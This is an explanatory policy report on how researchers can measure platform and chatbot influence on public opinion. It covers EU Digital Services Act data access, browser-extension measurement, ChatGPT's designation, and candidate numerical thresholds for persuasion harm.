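Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal route to data from very large platforms and search engines. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or to assess whether a company's measures against them are adequate. Researchers without vetting, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

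The vetted route has been open since October 2025, but by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). On 19 May, regulators had met the companies to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) drew lessons for other applicants from their own rejected request.

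The campaign group AlgorithmWatch made an early request for vetted access to find out whether Google's AI-written search summaries are drawing readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that the group was already using this access, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* mentions only a request.

Companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits under the DSA. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents that Tech Policy Press has built. The library should make it easier to spot when a company changes how it describes a risk from year to year. But the companies still choose most of what they measure, and a yearly report is too slow to catch a sudden change in exposure.

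#### Methods that need no permission

Browser extensions let researchers measure feeds without a platform's consent. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a participant's browser, passed them to the researchers' server and displayed the reordered result. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million feed items in six months, along with 84 million actions such as likes and shares. A smaller permanent panel could use the same technique to report weekly how much hostile political content people see.

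The main gap is phone use, because the extension worked only on computers. People who agree to install such software may also differ from those who refuse. Of the 17,095 people who installed this extension, only 9,386 met the conditions for the final sample. A platform could also change its website in ways that break an extension, so the method is not fully independent of the platform.

#### Chatbot conversations

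Outsiders have no comparable access to chatbot conversations. They can send a chatbot test questions and look for bias in the answers, but this can't show how often real users ask such questions. A browser extension could record conversations, though many people would be reluctant to share them. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant instead, which required a large budget for payments and produced data on a few thousand volunteers.

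The law may soon help a little. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation brings ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It is unsettled whether the designation also covers ordinary chat, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, which draws on an 18-month pilot with regulators and platforms, identifies large language models as the most urgent gap in the rules.

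Even if the law covers chat, the right to public data will be of little use because conversations are private. People tell chatbots about their health and relationships, so there are good reasons not to hand over transcripts. As a compromise, outside researchers could write the definitions and the counting software, and the company could run it and release only totals. Anthropic's figures on election conversations show that such totals are feasible, but Anthropic chose the categories itself.

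### Whether anyone has proposed a number

Nobody appears to have proposed a numerical level of polarisation, distrust or steering at which harm to collective judgement counts as serious. Existing figures measure other things, such as deaths and financial damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, or a service's size in the DSA's figure of 45 million monthly users. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend safety thresholds triggered by capability, but low exposure would be a problem for a threshold based on a persuasion score.

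One possible basis for a number is the margin of an election. If a ballot measure would otherwise fail by 49.5% to 50.5%, a shift of just over 0.5 points reverses the result. One overt conversation about basic income moved support by 21 points, so the share of voters who would need to have such a conversation is:

0.5 ÷ 21 ≈ 2.4%

This assumes that the effect doesn't fade and that nobody argues back. If only 40% of the effect lasted until the vote, the share would rise to about 6%. For well-known candidates, where perhaps one conversation in 25 changes a vote, it would be about 12.5% even if the effect didn't fade. A regulator could treat the lowest of these figures as a warning level for one-sided political conversations, because it can measure exposure before an election but usually can't measure the effect on votes.

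A regulator could also base the threshold on the existing trend, counting a feature as harmful if it added more than a year's normal rise in polarisation. In the United States that rise is about 0.6 degrees a year, which Stray and colleagues use as a yardstick. This rule is easy to explain, but it would allow more harm in countries where polarisation is already rising quickly.

Any such threshold also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which experts can't settle by measurement. Cremer and Whittlestone want early warnings to feed into public deliberation, for example through citizens' juries, and they point to Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a success. A jury would need to choose its threshold before seeing the results, because a company that knows its own figure can argue for a threshold just above it.
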